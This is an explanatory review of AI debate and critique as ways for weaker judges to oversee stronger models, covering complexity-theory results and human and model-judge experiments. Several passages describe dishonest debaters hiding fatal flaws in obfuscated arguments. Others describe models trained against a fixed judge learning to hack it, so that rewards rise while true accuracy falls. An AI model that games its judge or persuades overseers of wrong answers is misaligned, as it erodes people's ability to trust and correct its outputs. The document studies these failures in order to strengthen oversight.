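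A judge can decide the same class of mathematical problems, PSPACE, by questioning a single prover or by judging a debate between two opponents. The polynomial method for questioning a single prover can't use human judgment, but a debate can, because an opponent can keep narrowing the dispute until a person has only one small question to decide.

Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies only, and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Playing the games perfectly may take exponential time. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues list several mistakes that people make, such as accepting a bad argument because they already believe its conclusion.

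### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges, mostly using physics questions. They had added rules to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or changing what their words meant. But a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument.

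To defend an answer that may be wrong, a debater can pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and implies the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, either the debater is defending something true or the argument contains enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The debater doesn't need to know which assumptions are false, so questioning may not expose a lie.

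Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. The honest opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but has no idea which step is false. The judge has time to check 20 steps. Whether the judge or the opponent picks them, they include the false step only 2% of the time, so the judge accepts the wrong answer 98% of the time. An honest argument of the same length always passes, so *c*/*s* is about 1.02. The judge would have to check 950 steps to get *s* down to 5%.

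The opponent can say that the argument must have a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct argument, and the judge may be unable to tell the two cases apart. A judge who can't will either accept wrong answers by siding with the argument or reject right ones by siding with the opponent.

Arguments that can survive some errors are easier to check. If the conclusion above were false only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were false, 20 random checks would miss all the false steps at most 12% of the time, and *c*/*s* would be at least 8. But Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments in physics could also be long and fragile. In two examples, expanding less than half of the argument already produced around 30 claims. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about an individual claim to favor the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought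 this was probably unreasonable to expect.

They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can establish little more than what that debater could have written out and had checked in full, so most of the apparent gain from having an opponent disappears. In complexity terms, debate between polynomial-time debaters reaches only MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use randomness and has a small chance of error.

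The paper's simplest example is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has prime factors smaller than itself. An honest debater can show that it does with a standard test, without finding the factors. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but knowing which would help the opponent factor the number, and nobody knows how to factor it.

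Jan Leike replied in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that people could supervise this case. Someone can explain to them how the test works, and they can then accept its result without seeing a factor. He is right about the example, and Barnes and Christiano had also said that it wouldn't be a problem in practice. An expert may distrust a physics argument because of a feeling built up from hundreds of similar problems, so the physics questions are harder to handle this way. When intuitions can't be backed with evidence, Leike would still discard the work.

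### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid hidden flaws by requiring the answerer to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. In the 1,000-step example, the opponent can now find the false step by checking the steps in order, because each is small enough to evaluate by itself.

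They call this doubly-efficient debate because the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation and the judge needs very little. Suppose a procedure of *T* steps, some of which consult human judgment, can correctly answer a yes-or-no question. They prove that an honest debater can win using roughly *T* log *T* steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed stays constant however large *T* is.

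The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which the judge or a debater questions separate copies of a model that can't see one another's answers. A model that adjusts its answers to suit each question risks contradicting itself, as happened with the reversed questions about rivers and salt flats.

This version assumes that people always give the same judgment on the same step. A second theorem allows them to disagree at random. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, an AI answerer reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. When it leaves out a study because of a flaw in the method, it must predict what fraction of people would agree that the flaw exists, say three quarters. If the opponent challenges the prediction, raters vote on that one study, and the answerer wins if the vote is close enough to the prediction.

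Small errors in such predictions could add up, so the theorem assumes a limit *K* on their effect. If the probability of each human judgment changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments needed then grows with *K*², but not with the length of the argument. The judge is guaranteed to say "yes" at least 60% of the time when "yes" is the right answer and at most 40% of the time when it is wrong. Taking the majority of about 130 independent repetitions would raise the accuracy to 99%.

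A constant number of judgments can still be large, however. For *K* = 1, the published protocol's figures come to about 20 million human judgments on a single disputed step. Theorists rarely try to keep such constants low, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer judgments, but the theorem doesn't show that a handful is enough.

The more basic limitation is that somebody must be able to write the full argument. A one-bit answer becomes checkable if the model can support it with an argument that people would accept after reading every line, even if nobody has time to read it all. Questioning and an opponent don't help people check an answer that rests on patterns the model can't put into words.

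### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how few bits a judge can read and still decide a question correctly. They call this number the question's debate query complexity.

Suppose a computer can answer a yes-or-no question with a circuit of *m* gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The answerer claims "no" and writes down the output of every gate. The opponent then names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or points out that the final output is actually "yes". The judge reads log₂ *m* bits for the gate's number and three more for its output and two inputs, which is about 23 bits in total for a circuit with a million gates.

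The main theorem is that the questions a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra advice that depends only on the input's length. The judge can't do much better, because any question whose answer depends on every bit of the input requires reading at least log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read saves at most about three bits.

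The paper gives a figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That seems too optimistic as a general claim. About 20 bits is the minimum when every input bit matters, and the circuit method comes close to it only if the circuit is about as large as the input. If the number of gates were the cube of the input's length, the method would need about 63 bits, which is still very few.

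So the explanation for a one-bit answer can be enormous, but the evaluator needs to read only a few dozen bits of it if a capable opponent chooses which ones. The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge knows the circuit and makes no errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few bits are enough when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models behave this way. A bit from a circuit is also much easier to judge than a step in a medical argument, because a person may need a lot of context to decide whether that step follows from the one before.

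### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to deal with obfuscated arguments without writing everything out, by giving the opponent an easier job. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to state how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how their truth might be related, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the process repeats with that subclaim. At the final step, the judge compares the last estimate with human judgment. When the prover correctly identifies the direction of an error, it earns points in proportion to the size of the error.

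Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true but rejects the argument as a whole because one of them must be false. If the prover challenges one of these estimates, that subclaim is probably true, but then the estimate is only ten points too low, so the prover gains little. In the older form of debate, the opponent would have to guess which subclaim to attack and would usually lose.

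However, a dishonest estimator can say the same thing about ten true subclaims. The honest prover can then show only a ten-point error on any one subclaim, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. When the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. In the paper's example of a more stable argument, the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. In that case ρ is 4, regardless of the number of studies.

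The theorem has a part for each side, with *d* as the number of levels in the argument:

- An honest prover that can answer every subclaim, and has a ρ-stable argument, earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) points on average against any estimator.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average to at most (the fraction of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small error term. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover.

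A prover therefore earns the most by answering correctly. In the corresponding Stackelberg equilibrium, where the prover commits to its strategy first, it is right with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. The designers choose the tolerance ε, but a small one is hard to achieve. If they want the prover to be right more than 95% of the time, ε is 1%. If the arguments have ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, the prover must then have a stable argument that it fully understands on all but at most ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of the questions, or about one in 410,000.

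Stable arguments reduce the number of debates needed for training. With ten subclaims at each of five levels, an opponent that attacked subclaims at random would find a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, training should get a useful signal after roughly 4^5 debates, or about 1,000.

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists but not how to find one. The proof constructs it by repeatedly correcting its estimates against the true answers, which nobody has. The estimator's size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims at each level, and ten subclaims increase it by a factor of about a billion. Three of the authors found an error in the original definition of stability that affected the main theorem, and they fixed it in the July 2026 version.

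For yes-or-no answers, prover-estimator debate sacrifices completeness to protect soundness, because a right answer loses if the only available argument for it is fragile, as mathematical proofs usually are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to Lean and using debate for the rest. Their guarantee is also about average rewards over many questions, so it gives a reason to expect a well-trained prover to be right most of the time but doesn't certify the answer in any single debate.

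### When judges make the same mistake

All of these protocols reduce a large question to a few small judgments, so a wrong judgment at the end can decide the whole debate. The judge can manage random mistakes by repeating the question or asking more people. Suppose each of nine jurors has a 20% chance of misjudging a step. The majority is wrong about 2% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they all share the same misconceptions, in which case adding jurors doesn't help.

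According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata showed in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They argued that juries could reduce the risk if the jurors were diverse enough not to share the same biases. They also considered it crucial to know how judges perform on the worst claims a debater could lead them to, not only on typical ones.

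A judge can be far more accurate on typical claims than on the worst ones. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of the steps that come up in ordinary arguments, and the errors are scattered at random. If a dishonest debater can choose among 500 steps to support a false answer, there is about a 99% chance that the judge gets at least one of them wrong. The debater still has to find that step, but training that rewards winning is a way to find it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes hacking the judge as the default outcome of debate training with current models unless developers restrict the debaters, for example with word limits.

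When the judge is wrong about a step, an honest opponent can break it into smaller steps. This works if the judge is right about the smaller steps. If the judge holds the same false belief at every level, the opponent can't end on a true statement that the judge will accept.

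## In experiments, do critics and opponents help people judge short answers?

In practice, judges make mistakes and critics miss flaws, so we need experiments to measure how much critics and opponents help. In the simplest experiments, which have no competing advisors, the evaluator reads a critique and decides whether the flaw it describes is real.

### Critics for summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues, who measured the discriminator-critique gap, also tested whether critiques help people. They gave paid evaluators a passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, and asked them to write down every flaw they could find. In half the cases the evaluators also saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt with a click. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that their writers had planted. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the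 critiques and 27% of the time without them, and they took about as long either way.

To check whether evaluators were just adopting whatever the model suggested, the researchers asked the people who wrote the flawed summaries to judge every objection. These writers considered 71% of the objections valid when evaluators had help and 73% when they didn't. But the published averages imply that with help, invalid objections rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

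The test with planted flaws shows that critiques can lower *s*, but not how they affect *c*, because every summary in that test was flawed. On summaries that the model had written, evaluators found fault with 78% when they had critiques, compared with 54% without, and gave lower ratings. They may have detected more flaws or just marked more harshly.

OpenAI later tried the same idea on programs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. To keep the bugs subtle, they asked the programmers to check that an existing critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The researchers trained a model, CriticGPT, on people's ratings of critiques of this code.

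CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. People who started from its critiques wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and according to OpenAI, a second reviewer preferred the assisted reviews more than 60% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, but more than unassisted people did.

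McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to have found a problem, reviewers who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated them that poorly 6% of the time. Part of that difference comes from the critic having already picked out the suspicious answers, which is useful in itself.

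The experiment closest to judging a one-bit answer measured whether people reached the right verdict, which none of these figures does. As Leike described it in his 2024 talk, people saw programs that either passed or failed a set of tests and had to decide which were correct, without running the code or writing their own tests. People with a critic did better on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". He hoped that a critic built on a stronger model would have a clearer effect.

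Critics help people notice flaws, but there is much weaker evidence that they help people accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones. An evaluator who is told about more real bugs may not be more accurate overall if they are also told about more imaginary ones.

### Opponents when the judge can read the story

Two teams at New York University tested debate with questions about short stories and got different results, mainly because the experiments differed in who could read the story.

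Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had found that a single round of arguments didn't help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round in which professional writers attacked the first arguments. They kept the better 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment, with access to the story. In every condition, the judges also saw excerpts that supported each answer.

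With the excerpts alone, judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The difference wasn't significant. When the researchers changed the scoring to discourage guessing, judges gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one in both conditions. Judges had the excerpts in both conditions, so the experiment tested the effect of adding arguments to evidence, and the researchers found no benefit.

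### Opponents when the judge can't

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used hard questions from the same collection but did not let judges read the story. The 19 participants, mostly undergraduates on the university's debate team, took turns as advisors and judges. Judges saw the question, two possible answers, the advisors' arguments, and short quotations that the software had verified as genuine. Before seeing the arguments, judges nearly always put the odds close to 50-50.

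Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after assigned consultancy, which used a single advisor. The difference was significant across 154 debates and 96 consultancies, but the researchers added the consultancies four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed in the meantime.

Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 74%, judges must have accepted right answers about 88% of the time, so *c*/*s* was about 88/40, or 2.2. In a debate, accepting one answer means rejecting the other, so 84% accuracy gives a ratio of 84/16, or about 5.3.

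When GPT-4 replaced the human advisors, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right after 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. This seems to be mainly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Even with no opponent, judges accepted its right answers 74% of the time and its wrong ones 13% of the time, a ratio of about 5.7. GPT-4 also quoted the story less than half as much per round as the human advisors did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can now out-persuade elite debaters, so this result probably doesn't carry over to current systems.

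The human debates showed the judge less of the story than the consultancies did (3.5% of the text on average, compared with 5.8%), so the opponent did not help by revealing more of it. Which parts the judge saw seems to have mattered instead. Michael and colleagues sorted the judges' mistakes by cause, and in 52% of those made in consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it.

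Judges' accuracy therefore rose from about 50% to 74% with one unreliable advisor who could quote the story, and an opponent added another ten points. Many of those ten points may also come from quotation. The experiment didn't include a condition with quotations from both sides and no arguments, which would have shown how many.

Two influential papers from 2024 fit this account. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues again hid the stories from the judges. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped both human and model judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, tested model judges on mathematics, code and logic, with no hidden text. On these tasks, debate had little advantage over having the judge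 answer the question directly.

### Claims that people already have views on

Judges have no prior opinion to defend when the questions are about fictional stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used true-or-false claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Half of its 68 judges had mainstream views on the pandemic and half were skeptics. GPT-4o played the advisors, which cited reference sources in their arguments, and the judges could ask questions.

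Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The consultant influenced judges much more than the small change after consultancy suggests. After it made its case, judges' agreement with its assigned position rose from 62% to 84% when the position was right and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. The consultant was about equally persuasive either way, so *c*/*s* fell from about 1.6 to 1.3. In the debates the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.3.

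Judges' confidence was a poor guide too. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where they heard from only one advisor. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

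The advantage of debate over consultancy came mostly from people with mainstream views. Their accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% after consultancies and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debates. Skeptics improved with both, and the difference between the two methods wasn't significant for them.

In the newest of these studies, Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Nobody had a source text, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. Each person chose between two statements, read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

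Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

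The gain from debate looks real, but the final accuracy is not impressive. 53 of 92 answers were correct, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Two more groups read debates on the same topics before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That 11-point gain is probably a better estimate of the effect than the first group's 16-point gain.

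| Experiment | Judges | Questions | Who could see the source text | One advisor, before → after | Two opponents, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 16 people | Short stories | Writers and judges | Not tested | 74.8% → 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advisors | 19 people | Short stories | Advisors only | About 50% → 74% | About 50% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as advisor | From the same 19 | Short stories | Advisors only | About 50% → 80% | About 50% → 78% |
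| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people | COVID-19 claims | Advisors, who cited it | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 80 people (one advisor), 92 (two opponents) | Science and technology | Nobody | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

For Parrish and colleagues, the first figure is for judgments with excerpts but no arguments.

Judges gained the most when they started with no information and the advisors could quote the text that settled the question. They gained nothing from arguments about that text when they could read it themselves.

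Carro's participants improved without verified quotations, possibly because the debaters reminded them of things they already half knew. In a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flights, one side mentioned that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, while the other claimed that no aircraft could reliably fly at supersonic speeds for commercial use. A reader who has heard of Concorde can tell which side is wrong. An advisor arguing alone for the false side would have had no reason to mention Concorde. Such reminders would help only when the judge recognizes the decisive fact.

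All the consultants in the table had to defend the wrong answer about half the time. None of these experiments tested whether an opponent helps people catch the mistakes of a system that chooses its own answers, as ordinary AI systems do.

### When the judge is a model

Elasky and colleagues ran that test with models as judges. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic free to agree or disagree also gave its view. The weaker judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so neither side had hidden evidence to reveal.

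Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The gains were 7 to 16 percentage points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong solutions. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before, so *s* fell and *c* hardly changed, which is what an evaluator wants from a critic. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap with debate.

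In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking. The researchers read transcripts of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, had done so in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Instead, it summarized the critic's claims without testing them. In the three successful pairings, judges with a critic checked at least 91% of the time.

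The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. It does suggest an easy way to vet a critic before using it, by testing whether it does better than the judge on questions with known answers. For questions without known answers, one would have to assume the result carries over.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Leaving out the rebuttals changed between 1% and 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings and did not measurably change the score. A single critique takes much less effort than a full debate, and it works like the critiques of summaries and code, by giving the judge one specific thing to check.

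Model judges did less well in Carro's experiments. Without any special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite significant, and the small Gemma 3 model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from training, so they had little to gain and could still be talked out of a right answer. Khan's model judges had more to gain because they couldn't have known what was in the hidden stories.

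The contrast is sharpest for judges who began with a false belief about the general topic. People improved from 20.0% to 44.4% after a debate. When Carro's team gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same kind of false belief in its instructions, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. But the model may just have been following its instructions to hold the belief, whereas a person can learn that a belief is false. The team had also told the models to revise the belief if the debate gave them strong reasons, and the models may have treated the two instructions as conflicting.

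The size of the gap between debater and judge could also matter. Kenton's 2024 experiments found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro's models fit that pattern loosely, since the small ones did badly and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater. The human participants fit it less well, since they benefited even though they presumably knew far less than Claude Opus 4.5. Small models may be worse than people at following an argument, whatever their knowledge of the topic.

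These differences matter to anyone hoping to use models in place of human evaluators, because a method that works with human judges may fail with model judges, or the reverse. In Rahman's study of COVID-19 claims, model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Carro's team also tested juries, which theorists have proposed as a remedy for judges' systematic mistakes. After the human judges had voted, the team sorted them into groups of three and counted each group's votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did no better with seven members than with three. Seven-member panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate, while seven-member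 panels of copies got slightly worse. One would expect this difference if copies share the same errors.

### Training with debate

In the experiments above, the advisors were people or models that were no longer being trained. It is harder to know whether debate helps the judge when models are trained with it, because the debaters then have thousands of chances to learn what the judge gets wrong.

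A 2023 attempt to train models to debate didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, with models that learned by debating copies of themselves.

The most informative comparison so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton and colleagues (2026). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judge supplies the reward instead of a person. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that did not change during training. They measured accuracy against the problems' known answers.

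When the model was trained without an opponent, the judge's rewards kept rising while the model's true accuracy rose briefly and then fell, as one would expect when a model is rewarded for being believed. With a critic arguing against the model, the judge stayed reliable throughout training, and accuracy reached a higher peak and held up over many further steps. The reported improvement was 45% of the "performance gap", which normally means the difference in performance between a weak baseline and a model trained on correct answers.

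This supports a stronger conclusion than the tests with finished models, because training rewarded the model for exploiting the judge, and the critic kept this from ruining the training. But a critic that is rewarded when the judge sides with it can also gain by exploiting the judge. It can talk the judge out of a right answer, which lowers *c*, just as a persuasive wrong answer raises *s*. This risk is behind Kenton and colleagues' warning about unrestricted debaters.

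Other teams have run into related problems. Wells and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, also used a weaker model as judge. Training improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Guan and Hou trained language models in prover-estimator debate, the method theorists designed to cope with hidden flaws. Their paper, *When Debate Fails*, describes misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

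In Kenton's experiment, the judge was a fixed model marking mathematics, where a judge willing to do the work can recompute a disputed step. If people were judging answers about medicine or policy, a trained critic would have many more ways to persuade them without being right. A person who accepted its objections too readily would reject good answers, and without an answer key, nobody would notice this from the rewards alone.
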